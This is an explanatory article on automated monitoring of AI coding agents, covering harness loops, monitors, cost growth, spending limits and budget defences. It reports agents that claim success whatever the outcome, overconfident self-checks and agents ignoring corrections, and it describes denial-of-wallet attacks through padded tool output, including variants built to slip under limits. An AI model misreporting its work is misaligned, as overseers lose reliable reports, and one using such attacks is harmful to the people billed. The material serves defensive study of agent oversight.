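# Automated monitoring of AI coding agents: runaway costs, broken environments, security flaws and what reaches a human

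## Coding agents, their sandboxes and the monitors that watch them

A coding agent is a large language model that works on software in a loop. It chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a test, receives the result, and chooses again until it decides the task is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A developer can watch one agent and correct it as it works, but teams also run many agents at once and leave them unattended for hours, so nobody sees a run go wrong as it happens. An agent may spend money on a fix that will never work, keep trying to work on a machine that has broken, or write code with a security hole.

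Automated monitors are meant to notice such things sooner than a person would. A monitor is a program or model, separate from the working agent, that reads signals from the agent's work and can act on them.

### One run, step by step

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The *harness* is the program around the model that runs its commands, keeps its history and decides when it stops. A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task, from start to stop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how a run proceeds in Codex. Suppose the task is to repair a function that fails a test.

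1. The harness assembles a prompt: general instructions, a list of tools the model may use, a description of the machine, and the task.
2. It sends the prompt to the model. Models read and write text in *tokens*, units of roughly a word or part of a word, and providers measure and bill use in tokens.
3. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, here to run the tests.
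4. The harness runs the command and appends the output to the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back. The model now has the error message in front of it and asks to read a file, then to edit it, then to run the tests again.
6. At some point the model replies with a plain message and no tool call. The harness takes that as the end.

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes a small research agent whose complete loop takes 18 lines of Python, and reports the same kind of loop in Codex and in OpenCode, an open-source agent. On ten small maintenance tasks, the research agent averaged 7.1 tool calls and 3,342 tokens. Larger jobs can take hundreds of calls, and because the harness resends the history with every call, costs grow faster than the number of steps.

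Harnesses usually have other ways to end a run. The harness in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) stops when the model makes no more tool calls, when it has used up its allotted turns, or when 30 minutes have passed. Only the first condition relates to whether the work is finished, and it relies on the model's judgment.

The text a model receives at each call is its *context*, and the maximum length of that text is the model's context window. When the history gets too long, the harness replaces it with something shorter. Valente's agent goes further and resends only the four most recent steps plus a brief summary. So an agent late in a long run may no longer have the details of what it tried an hour ago, which is one reason to keep a full record elsewhere.

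That record, the *trace*, contains the model calls, tool calls, outputs, times and costs of a run. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, describes it as a tree, with the run at the top and each call beneath it. Its sample entry for one tool call gives the tool's name, a duration of 1,247 milliseconds, the status "ok", 412 tokens in, 88 tokens out and an estimated cost of $0.0021. The guide recommends summarising a run from these entries, not from the model's own account of what it did.

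The commands run in a *sandbox*, an isolated container or virtual machine. In Codex, the opening prompt states which folders the sandbox lets the agent write to and whether it has network access. Those limits apply only to Codex's own command-line tool, so tools that a user connects from outside have to enforce their own.

Where the sandbox runs affects what a monitor can detect. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that put the harness, log and sandbox in one container. From outside, a harness bug, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. After the engineers separated the parts, a dead container showed up as a failed tool call, and the harness could start a replacement container. They also moved credentials out of reach of code the model writes.

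The *workbench* is everything a team's agents work in: the harness, sandboxes, credentials, budgets and logs. Faults can start anywhere in it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of how harnesses change over time, reports that updating the harness can change an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same, and that the harness affects how many tokens a task takes and whether the agent gets stuck in a loop.

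### A night with 200 agents

A hypothetical case shows the kind of problem a monitor has to handle. A team wants to move a large codebase to a new version of its web framework. It splits the work into 200 pieces, starts one agent on each at ten in the evening, each in its own sandbox without internet access, and goes home. By morning, 197 runs have gone well and three have not.

One agent gets stuck in a loop. Its tests fail with an import error, so it edits the import, reruns the tests and gets the same error. It repeats this for six hours. In the trace, the edits differ slightly but the test output never changes.

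This pattern is easy to see but hard to write a rule for. An engineering post from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) recommends blocking identical consecutive calls, but that would miss this loop because an edit always comes between two test runs. *AgentTether* (2026), a monitoring system for agents, flags repeated calls to one tool with identical arguments. That would catch the repeated test command, but it would also flag a healthy agent that runs the same tests many times while fixing one bug after another. The looping run differs because its test result stays the same.

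**The full-disk run.** Another sandbox runs out of disk space at about midnight. The compiler fails because it cannot write a file, followed by the package manager, the version-control system and the test runner. Commands that only read files keep working. In the trace, unrelated commands start failing at the same time, regardless of what the agent just edited. The agent sees only the error messages and may well start "repairing" correct code.

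**The open-network run.** Someone misconfigured a third sandbox, so it can reach the internet. The agent downloads a package from a public site and carries on. Every call has the status "ok", and the work may go better than in the other runs. The only clue in the trace is an outside address that should not be there. If the agent never uses the connection, the trace contains no clue, and a monitor can find the fault only by testing the sandbox itself, for instance by trying to reach an outside address, which should fail.

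### What a monitor does

A monitor reads signals, decides whether they indicate a problem, acts, and escalates to a human anything it cannot or should not settle alone.

Wink, a monitor in use at Meta, is a good example of the first three. It sends the trace so far to a second language model at fixed intervals, every five steps in one experiment (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, *Wink*, 2026). That model compares the trace with a list of known misbehaviours, such as loops, ignored instructions and repeated tool errors. If it finds one, it writes a short correction, which the harness inserts into the agent's context. The agent does not wait for the check, and the engineer using it does not see the correction. Meta's classifiers found some misbehaviour in 29% of about 43,000 sampled runs, and loops in 5%.

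Fixed rules can also decide when an agent gets advice. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, argue that one model should not both judge a run and advise on it, since a model asked for advice tends to find something to advise about. Their system, LivePlan, represents the run as a graph of actions and a sequence of phases (locate the bug, reproduce it, patch, validate). Before each action, it applies rules that detect cycles, skipped phases and phases that last too long. A second model gives advice only when a rule is triggered.

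The test used SWE-bench Pro, a set of real repair tasks from software projects. An agent running on the model DeepSeek-V3 solved 21.8% of the tasks unmonitored, 28.8% when an adviser checked in every five steps, and 34.1% when rules decided when to call the same adviser. With two other models, using rules beat checking in every five steps by two to three percentage points. The adviser was a stronger model than the agent, which probably explains part of the gain over the unmonitored agent. It doesn't explain the difference between the two ways of calling the adviser, since both used the same one.

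*Cadence* (2026), which describes another system for guiding coding agents, points out that rules miss reasoning errors that only a reader of the text would notice, and that a model checking in the background may finish after the damage is done.

Once a monitor has found something, it has a range of actions open to it:

| Action | What happens | On the night of the 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The monitor records the event and the run continues | One test command takes twice as long as usual |
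| Warn | It sends an alert and the run continues | A run's cost passes three times the average |
| Steer | It adds advice to the agent's context, or refuses one action and gives the reason | It points out to the looping agent that five edits have produced the same error |
| Halt | It pauses or ends the run | The looping agent carries on regardless |
| Repair | It fixes or replaces part of the workbench | It frees disk space or moves the work to a new sandbox |
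| Call a human | It hands over the problem with the evidence | It reports the sandbox with internet access |

Steering can mean advising an agent or blocking its actions. When an agent has spent a long time searching the code, LivePlan only gives advice, because a difficult bug may need a long search. When an agent is about to submit a patch it has not validated, LivePlan blocks the submission, up to a set number of times in a row. Many harnesses let a team do something similar with *hooks*, which are commands the team writes to run at fixed points in the agent's loop. *YUL* (2026), a paper on the security of the outside packages that agents install, explains that a hook can block a tool call without relying on the model's judgment. The model then receives the hook's message instead of a result.

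The soft form works only if the agent takes the advice. Nanda and colleagues report that agents recovered in 91% of runs where Wink stepped in once, but there was no comparison group for that figure, and some agents would have recovered anyway. The effects were much smaller in the randomised comparisons. With corrections switched on, the share of checks that found misbehaviour fell from 18.6% to 15.1%, tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. The agent had ignored the advice in 37% of the failures that the team examined by hand. A monitor therefore needs a firmer fallback, such as a circuit breaker, which is a rule that can block all further calls in a run.

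### Self-assessment, test suites and server monitoring

Asking a coding agent how its work is going would cost less than monitoring it, but the answer is unreliable. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a coding agent working in business software almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong.

A fresh copy of a coding agent's model can be overconfident about the agent's work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave finished patches for 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks to a second agent built on the same model. With Gemini 3 Pro, the second agent predicted success 77% of the time, but the true rate was 22%. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it predicted success 73% of the time, and the true rate was 35%. These models date from late 2025, and the gap may have narrowed since. Telling the second agent to look for bugs,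 instead of asking whether the patch was correct, reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points. A good monitor therefore needs to be separate from the working agent and also to have evidence that doesn't depend on how plausible the work looks, such as repeated errors, costs and the state of the disk.

A test suite is firmer evidence, but it checks only the finished code, and only in the cases somebody thought to cover. Valente's agent failed two of its ten tasks, and the visible tests passed both times. In one, it had renamed a function and left another module importing the old name. Tests also don't show how the agent produced the code. AAIF cites the AgentLens study, which classed 10.7% of passing runs as lucky because they included blind retries, steps backwards or missing checks. An agent can also pass every test while running in a sandbox with an open network.

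Ordinary server monitoring tracks whether a service is up, how fast it responds and how many errors it returns. All three look normal during the looping run, because the model provider answers every request promptly and the sandbox executes every command, yet six hours of work produce nothing. AAIF describes a real case at a company called Port of Context, whose sales and marketing agent kept failing partway through its runs. The cause looked like a flaky tool or a temporary problem with the model. Someone then counted tokens and found that the agent was loading so much raw text that it hit a usage limit late in each run, when most of the budget was already gone. Server monitoring is still useful because a disk alarm would catch the full-disk run, as long as someone had set one up on all 200 sandboxes.

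### Recall, precision, false alarms and AUC

A monitor can be judged by a few numbers. Suppose that on a worse night, 20 of the 200 runs have a real problem. The monitor flags 25 runs, 16 of them correctly.

- *Recall* is the share of real problems that the monitor flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- *Precision* is the share of flags that are real problems: 16 of 25, or 64%.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of healthy runs that the monitor flags: 9 of 180, or 5%.

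Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure when problems are rare, according to Google's machine-learning course. On the first night, three of the 200 runs were bad, so a monitor that never flagged anything would have been 98.5% accurate.

Precision also falls when bad runs are rare. On that first night, the same monitor, with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, would flag two or three of the bad runs and about ten of the 197 healthy ones. Its precision would drop from 64% to about 20%, so about four in five flags sent to the person on call would be false alarms. A precision figure therefore means little without the share of runs that really had problems. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% precision from Wink's classifiers, in a setting where nearly a third of runs went wrong in some way.

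Most monitors produce a risk score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more problems but usually lowers precision. The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures the scores independently of the threshold. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random failing run as riskier than a random successful one, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1.0 is perfect, as Google's *Classification* lesson explains. Suppose two failing runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a failing run with a successful one, and the failing run scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

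An overconfident judge can still have a high AUC if it is less confident about the runs that fail than about those that succeed. The judges that Kaddour and colleagues tested mostly were not less confident about failing runs. Their AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.64 when they assessed tasks before the work began or after it had ended, and with only 100 tasks, several of those scores cannot be distinguished from chance.

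## What counts as runaway spending

Runaway spending is cost that keeps rising with no prospect of a result. A clear case is the agent that repeated one failing test for six hours on the night with 200 agents. Every call added to the bill, and the trace contained no evidence that the next edit would do better than the last.

Whether spending counts as runaway depends on what would happen next, so a monitor can only estimate it. Runaway spending also differs from going over budget, which only means passing a limit somebody set in advance. A run can go over budget one step before it succeeds, or stay under budget with no chance of succeeding.

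### Hard cases

If an agent spends $3,000 restructuring a large codebase and the result works, the spending is high but not runaway, because it produced something useful. Pike (2026) gives a real example in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*. His startup was spending $10,000 a week on agents before he added up the bills. The agents were fixing merge conflicts, outdated dependencies and other chores, and his co-founder was shipping 30 code changes in a day. Pike decided the spending was too high because the same money would hire a good engineer. Within days, the two founders had cut the bill sharply and kept most of the speed. A monitor that halted those agents would have stopped useful work that the team only needed to do more cheaply.

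An agent on a small model that retries a failing command forever counts as runaway spending, even though it costs only five cents an hour and nobody would notice the money. The task never gets done, and the same fault on 200 agents would cost $480 over a weekend.

A long search that fails is harder to classify. An agent might spend three hours on a rare crash, rule out one cause after another, and report that it could not find the bug. It would be unfair to call that runaway just because it failed, since each step narrowed the search and the next might have found the bug. A long run is also weak evidence that the agent will fail. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) at first stopped every run at 60 turns, which cut off 112 of them. With a limit of 120 turns, 108 of the 112 finished. However, the model nearly always solved the tasks in that experiment, so a long run there was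 more likely to succeed than one on an arbitrary task.

The last case involves automatic top-ups. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, was debugging a project from his phone at dinner when he saw that his weekend of coding had cost $1,000. He had set his prepaid token wallet to add another $1,000 whenever it ran out. Many of his staff have to ask for approval when they hit spending limits, but he had no limit.

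Jenkins blames some of the waste on the agent's mistakes and some on conversations that drifted towards things he turned out not to want. He was reading the replies and could have changed direction at any point, so this waste probably doesn't count as runaway spending. The wallet removes a point at which spending would otherwise have stopped, and it would have kept paying for an agent stuck in a loop, but it isn't runaway spending either.

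### Why long runs cost so much

A turn is one call to the model together with the tool calls that follow from it. Suppose each turn adds *k* tokens to the context, and the harness sends the whole context again every time. The first call sends *k* tokens, the second sends 2*k*, and the *n*th sends *nk*. Over *n* turns, the provider bills this many input tokens:

*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *k* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

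With *k* = 2,000, a run of 50 turns uses 2.55 million input tokens and a run of 100 turns uses 10.1 million. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total. The last call of the 100-turn run sends 200,000 tokens, even if the agent uses it only to run one more test.

The value of 2,000 is realistic. *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. In steps where the context grew, it grew by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. The formula leaves out the instructions and tool descriptions at the start of the prompt, which add to every call. It also assumes that the harness never shortens the history, but in about one in ten of the recorded sessions, the harness replaced a nearly full context with a summary, and growth started again from a low level.

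### What caching changes

Providers reduce these costs with prefix caching. When a prompt begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses its earlier work on that text and charges less for it. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong et al., 2026) reports that cached input costs between a fortieth and a tenth of the normal input price on current price lists.

The table applies this to the example. It uses prices of $3 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones, which *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) gives for Anthropic's Sonnet model. The table leaves out the cost of the model's output and any surcharge for writing to the cache.

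| Turns | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.55 million | $7.65 | $1.04 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | $30.30 | $3.57 |
| 200 | 40.2 million | $120.60 | $13.14 |

Caching makes the 100-turn run more than eight times cheaper, but the bill still more than triples each time the number of turns doubles. The cost of new tokens grows in proportion to the number of turns, while the cost of cached tokens grows with its square, so cached tokens eventually make up most of the bill. In this example, that happens after turn 21. The same pattern appears in a real $12.93 conversation that exe.dev's *expensively quadratic* breaks down call by call. Cached reads made up half the cost by the time the context reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% by the end.

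A monitor that multiplies all input tokens by the full price will therefore greatly overestimate the cost. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) recalculated the cost of 600 published runs and found that, with a nearly perfect cache, 98.6% of their input tokens would be read from the cache. Ignoring the discount for those tokens overstated the cost about sevenfold. The number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of tool outputs explained 4%. The effect of turns partly follows from the cost formula, since every extra turn means reading everything again, but the result still suggests that a monitor looking for unusual costs should start by counting turns.

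Caching also makes deleting old material from the context a poor way to cut costs. The cache only works up to the first change in the prompt, so after a deletion the provider charges full price once for all the text after the deleted part. Yang and colleagues give an example in which cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Deleting an old output of 1,000 tokens saves the equivalent of 100 full-price tokens on each later call. If 5,000 tokens come after it, reprocessing them costs the equivalent of an extra 4,500 full-price tokens, so the deletion pays for itself only after 45 more calls.

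They also tested a common policy that hides all but the ten latest tool outputs. Without a cache discount, it saved 19% to 25%. With cached tokens at a tenth of the price, it made runs 116% more expensive for one model and 87% for another. Agents sometimes took more steps because of the missing information, which added to the cost. A monitor that trims an expensive run's history to save money may therefore make the run more expensive.

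### How much runs of the same task differ

A monitor needs an estimate of what a run should cost to detect when it costs too much. Two studies from 2026 measured how much cost varies, and their main figures seem to conflict. One reports differences of up to 30-fold between runs of the same task, and the other reports a typical spread of 1.34.

The larger figure comes from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, April 2026), which tested eight models from 2025 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from software projects. Each model attempted each task four times, for about 16,000 runs in total. The 30-fold difference was the most extreme in the study. On average, a model's most expensive attempt at a task cost about twice as much as its cheapest.

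Smékal's figure, published in August, describes the ordinary case. He used one model, Kimi K3, and only five tasks, but ran each combination of task, task description and thinking effort 15 times, for a total of 2,700 runs. The 1.34 is a geometric standard deviation, which measures spread as a factor instead of an amount. If a run typically costs $1.00, about two-thirds of its repeats should cost between $0.75 and $1.34.

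The two studies agree fairly well. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a spread of 1.34 means that the most expensive of four runs will cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the factor of two that Bai and colleagues observed. A run at twice its usual cost is therefore somewhat unusual, and one at ten times its usual cost is worth investigating.

The usual cost is hard to know because costs vary far more between tasks than between repeats of one task. Among Smékal's five tasks, the median cost ranged from $0.11 to $1.16. Costs vary even more in real use. In the data of Zhu and colleagues, the median session cost $0.61, the average was $9.70, and the most expensive 1% cost $178 or more. An alarm set at three times that average, or $29, would miss a session that should have cost $0.60 and had already wasted $20, and it would flag many long sessions in which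 nothing was wrong.

Spending more on a task did not reliably lead to success. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four attempts by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, the models repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. The models also generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about two million for Kimi-K2. The researchers think the models keep trying because they can't reliably detect when they can't solve a task. Hard tasks may also take more reading, but that would not explain why the difference varied so much between models.

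### Estimating the cost in advance

People's estimates of a task's difficulty are a poor guide to its cost. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a developer more than an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average task they expected to take under 15 minutes.

The agents did not do much better when Bai and colleagues asked them to inspect a task and estimate its tokens without attempting it. The correlation between estimates and actual use was 0.39 at best, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. All eight models guessed too low, especially for input tokens, and two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task. An agent's estimate might help to pick out the expensive tasks in a batch, but it would be a bad spending limit because healthy runs would keep exceeding it.

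A trial run gives a better estimate of a task's cost. Smékal measured how cost changed with the task description and the model's thinking effort on four of his five tasks, then used that pattern to predict the fifth task's cost under 32 other combinations of the two. The median error was 161% when the prediction used no runs of the fifth task. It fell to 36% with one run, which cost 11 cents, and to 25% with ten such runs. With one trial run, a team would still have to multiply the prediction by 1.9 to cover the actual cost in 90% of cases.

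The method is limited because the trial run has to attempt the task. On tasks like these the trial will usually succeed, leaving no need for another run. The method makes most sense for work that a team repeats, such as a nightly job that starts from the same instructions. In the 200-agent migration, each agent works once on a different piece of code, so a trial run of one piece would be a poor guide to the next. The monitor would have to judge most runs by what happens during them.

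### A catalogue of 63 overruns

These experiments use tasks that other researchers chose for testing, and few of their runs went badly wrong. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) is the most detailed source on failures in actual use. It catalogues 63 confirmed budget overruns in software for building and running agents, including coding agents. Khan drew the cases from public reports on GitHub, where developers discuss faults in their software, and also built and tested a budget mechanism.

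He started with agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and kept those that offered a budget or token limit or had an issue title reporting excessive costs. He then searched the reports of 21 projects for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". This produced 110 relevant entries from 2023 to 2026: the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged a gap in their project's cost controls, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

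Khan sorted the 110 entries into eight classes by cause. The largest contains 27 retry loops, in which software repeats a failing call. Another 22 entries concern poor visibility of costs, and 13 concern contexts that grow out of control. Smaller classes include sub-agents that draw on a shared budget at the same time and images that inflate the context. In one report, a single image made the context 31 times too large. The most expensive incident cost one user about $2,150, and a fault in Claude Code's handling of long contexts cost another user $235 in four days.

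Not all of these are runaway spending as defined here. A retry loop usually is, but when a framework displays the wrong cost, the money may have gone to good work.

The classes are also somewhat uncertain. Two raters sorted the entries independently and reached moderate agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much better, at 0.837, on the simpler question of whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request. Neither figure validates the count of 63, because Khan separated confirmed overruns from other entries in a step the raters did not score.

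The catalogue can't show how common overruns are because, as Khan acknowledges, he chose projects partly for their cost complaints. Nobody knows how many normal runs there were alongside the 63 bad ones, or how many overruns went unreported. Khan also checked 20 popular agent projects without selecting for cost complaints, and found possible overrun reports in 12 of them. So the problem isn't confined to a few careless projects, but the number of projects with complaints doesn't show what share of runs go wrong.

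The same caution applies to his observation that nobody prevented any of the overruns before a user had paid for it. People would rarely file bug reports about overruns that a limit prevented, so the catalogue would contain few of them even if limits worked well.

### Loops with no limit in the code

Another way to look for runaway spending is to search the code that runs agents for loops that nothing will stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this without running the code. The researchers applied it to 6,549 public Python agent projects, and it flagged 74 loops. Two of them reviewed each loop by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

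One of the confirmed loops is in a project called LiteRAG, in the part that asks a model to plan a task:

1. The program sets a variable called `success` to false and enters a loop that continues until `success` is true.
2. It asks the model for a plan.
3. It tries to convert the reply into a format that the rest of the program can use.
4. If the conversion fails, the program discards the error and goes back to step 2. If the conversion works but the program rejects the plan, it sets `success` to false again and also goes back.

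The loop normally ends when the model produces a usable plan. But the code does not limit attempts, time or tokens, so if the model keeps making the same formatting mistake, the program keeps requesting new replies and the cost keeps rising. An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar fault. When the model returns an empty reply, the program adds a message asking for a real one and tries again, so the context also grows with every attempt.

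The tool finds such faults by building a graph of how control passes between model calls, tools and agents, including connections that a framework creates implicitly. It looks for cycles that contain something costly, such as a model call, and checks whether a firm limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a firm limit, and neither does a limit on an inner loop that the outer loop can restart. A language model then filters out likely false alarms before the human review. The six false alarms that remained had limits that were hard to find, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

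The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned. The true share with such loops is probably higher, because the tool covers only eight agent frameworks and the researchers found seven more unbounded loops when they checked the warnings of two other methods. The review confirmed that the 68 loops could run without end, but did not establish that any had ever cost anyone money.

The scan also leaves out the kind of loop the agent fell into on the night with 200 agents. That harness might have had sensible limits on turns and time, and no fault in its code. The agent could have chosen a different action at any turn but kept choosing the same useless one. Hou and colleagues exclude this behaviour because it isn't visible in the source code, so a monitor has to detect it while the agent is running.

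## Spending limits and how they fail

A monitor can stop an agent from repeating a useless action by counting something, such as calls, minutes or dollars, and acting when the count gets too high. It doesn't need to know why the agent is repeating the action. An alert only sends a warning, a cap refuses further paid calls, and a tripped circuit breaker usually keeps the run blocked until a person resets it.

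| Limit | What the monitor stores | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Step cap | Number of model calls so far | The number reaches a maximum |
| Time cap | Start time of the run | The run has lasted too long |
| Repeated-call rule | The last tool call and a counter | The same call, with the same arguments, comes several times in a row |
| No-progress rule | Recent actions and their results | The same action keeps giving the same result |
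| Anomaly alert | Average and spread of past costs | A cost lies far above the average |
| Cost cap | Total spent so far | The total reaches the budget |

### Steps, repeats and missing progress

A step cap is simple and stops any loop that keeps calling the model, but the price of a step varies. If two agents both stop at 50 turns and one adds five times as much text to its context each turn, its input costs five times as much. Khan reproduced a reported retry loop in several agent frameworks, using step caps in place of a budget of about half a cent. With an Anthropic model, spending reached about 14 times that budget. A step cap can also be too low, as Smékal's 60-turn limit was for runs that went on to finish. Time caps have similar faults, but unlike step caps, they end a run when a command hangs and the agent makes no more calls.

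A repeated-call rule misses loops like the one on the night with 200 agents, where edits separated the test runs. A no-progress rule looks at results as well:

1. After each tool call, store the action and its result, leaving out details such as times that change on every run.
2. Count how often the same pair has occurred recently.
3. At, say, the third occurrence, add a correction to the agent's context.
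4. If the pair keeps occurring, halt the run.

For the looping agent, the pair is the test command and the import error, whatever edits come in between.

Microsoft includes a rule like this in TokenOps, its open-source system for controlling the cost of agent runs. An agent that keeps checking whether a long build has finished can trigger such a rule by mistake, because it gets the same answer each time. An agent whose useless edits each produce a new error will never trigger it.

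### Alerts against a baseline

An anomaly alert compares a run with earlier ones. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data first, because a detector with too little history produces false alarms and people stop trusting it. The monitor then sends a warning at two standard deviations from the baseline and a critical alert at three. (The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average.)

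AWS also suggests an alert when a session uses five times the average number of tokens. But a few very expensive sessions, like those Zhu and colleagues recorded, can inflate both the average and the standard deviation, so either kind of alert may come too late.

For a job that a team repeats, the monitor can use the logarithms of costs instead. Smékal measured a spread of 1.34, which puts two standard deviations at 1.8 times the usual cost and three at 2.4 times. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, about 2% of healthy runs will exceed the lower threshold, causing four or five false warnings in a night of 200 runs. A task that an agent does only once has no usual cost to compare with.

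Cloud providers also look for anomalies in a customer's total bill. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) describes alerts that compare a project's daily AI costs with a learned baseline and list the three items that contributed most to a rise. These alerts could reveal a problem across a whole fleet of agents, but in a fleet of 200 they would miss a single looping agent that spent a few dollars. They also don't stop the spending themselves, so an alert sent at midnight saves no money until somebody reads it.

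### Denial-of-wallet attacks

In a *denial-of-wallet* attack, an attacker uses crafted inputs to run up a victim's bill. Suppose a coding agent looks up documentation through an outside service whose answers an attacker controls. The attacker returns a plausible page that contains a lot of useless text and suggests requesting the next page. The harness keeps the page in the context, so the victim pays for the useless text again on every later model call.

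Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Persistent Billable State*, using a small test with a document-search tool. They added 400 tokens of padding to the tool's first answer only, and each of the next three calls contained about 404 extra tokens. When they padded every answer, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then 1,214 tokens. The agent still completed its task, so nothing in the final answer would have revealed the attack.

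In the larger experiments, the most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, while the most expensive of nine normal sessions cost $0.025. Most of the added cost comes from keeping the agent running for more turns. When the researchers limited both kinds of session to four turns, the plainest attack raised costs by only 25% to 31%.

One of their defences is a rule about how fast the prompt grows. Let *p*ₜ be the number of input tokens at turn *t*, *p*₁ the number at the first turn, and Δ*p*ₜ = *p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁ the growth since the previous turn. The rule stops the run if

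Δ*p*ₜ > τ_abs, or if both Δ*p*ₜ/*p*₁ > θ and Δ*p*ₜ > τ_min.

Here τ_abs is the largest growth allowed in one turn and θ is the largest growth allowed relative to the first prompt. The minimum τ_min prevents a run with a tiny first prompt from tripping the rule over a small increase. The paper's moderate setting uses τ_abs = 10,000, θ = 3 and τ_min = 2,000. Applied to a short series of prompts, it gives:

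| Turn | Prompt tokens | Growth | Growth ÷ first prompt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | – | – | Continue |
| 2 | 2,300 | 1,800 | 3.6 | Continue, because growth is below 2,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 1,700 | 3.4 | Continue, for the same reason |
| 4 | 6,500 | 2,500 | 5.0 | Stop |

The rule behaves differently for a coding agent, whose first prompt contains long instructions and tool descriptions. If that prompt has 15,000 tokens, growth would have to pass 45,000 tokens to exceed the relative limit, so only the absolute limit of 10,000 tokens matters. A healthy agent would exceed that limit by reading a 12,000-token file, while an agent that loops all night and adds 2,000 tokens per turn would stay under it.

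### Four defences and their measured effect

Zhang and colleagues combine the growth rule with three fixed limits. The harness runs all four checks between a tool's result and the next model call.

| Defence | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Token budget | 50,000 input tokens per session, 20,000 per turn |
| Growth rule | As in the example above |
| Tool-use limit | 5 tool turns in a row, 3 calls per turn, 15 calls in total |
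| Cost breaker | $0.10 per session |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against strict, moderate and relaxed versions of these settings, and the defences stopped every attack under all three. Without the growth rule, the other defences stopped five of the six kinds of attack two to four turns later, by which time the victim had paid 4 to 15 times as much. A replay can't show how an attacker would adapt, so the researchers also built attacks to evade particular defences. One of these grew by 9,999 tokens per turn, just below the limit, and the token budget caught it on the third turn. In live tests, the defences stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next model call, and a provider's limit on request size blocked the other two.

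On 1,050 harmless runs, the growth rule raised two false alarms, both in runs with very small first prompts. A plain ceiling of 20,000 prompt tokens raised none and also stopped all six kinds of attack, but only after the victim had paid for 26% of the attack, compared with 5% under the growth rule. For a small team, the plain ceiling may be good enough.

The tool-use limit did much worse on normal work. In one test, it interrupted all 60 of the longer workflows, even though they needed only 8 to 12 steps. The researchers then changed it to allow more steps as long as the context wasn't growing unusually fast. The new version interrupted none of the 60, and the combined defences still stopped all 41 attacks. Most of the settings would need to be far higher for coding agents. A large coding job can take hundreds of tool calls, and the median session that Zhu and colleagues recorded cost six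 times the moderate cost limit.

Few developers of tool servers have built in protections like these. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public projects that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They found a working safeguard in 17, only one of which limited cost. They reported the risk to the maintainers of the protocol's Python software, who replied that the application running the agent is responsible for limiting what goes back into the model's context.

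### Counting after a call and reserving before it

A basic cost cap adds up the price of each call once the provider reports it. Before the next call, it checks whether the total is still under the budget. The check can't include the cost of that next call, so the last call can push the total over the budget.

Suppose the budget is $10.00, the run has spent $9.80, and each call costs $0.60. The monitor allows the next call because the total is still under the budget, and spending reaches $10.40. The monitor then refuses the call after that, so the overshoot is at most the price of one call.

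The overrun can be much larger with several agents. If five agents share the budget and all check it at the same moment, each sees $9.80 and goes ahead. Together they spend another $3.00, which brings the total to $12.80. If all 200 agents did this at once, the total would reach $129.80. Programmers call this a *race* because the result depends on which of several simultaneous operations finishes first.

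Reserving money before each call prevents both problems:

1. Estimate the most that the call could cost.
2. In a single step that no other agent can interrupt, check whether that amount fits in the remaining budget and, if it does, set it aside.
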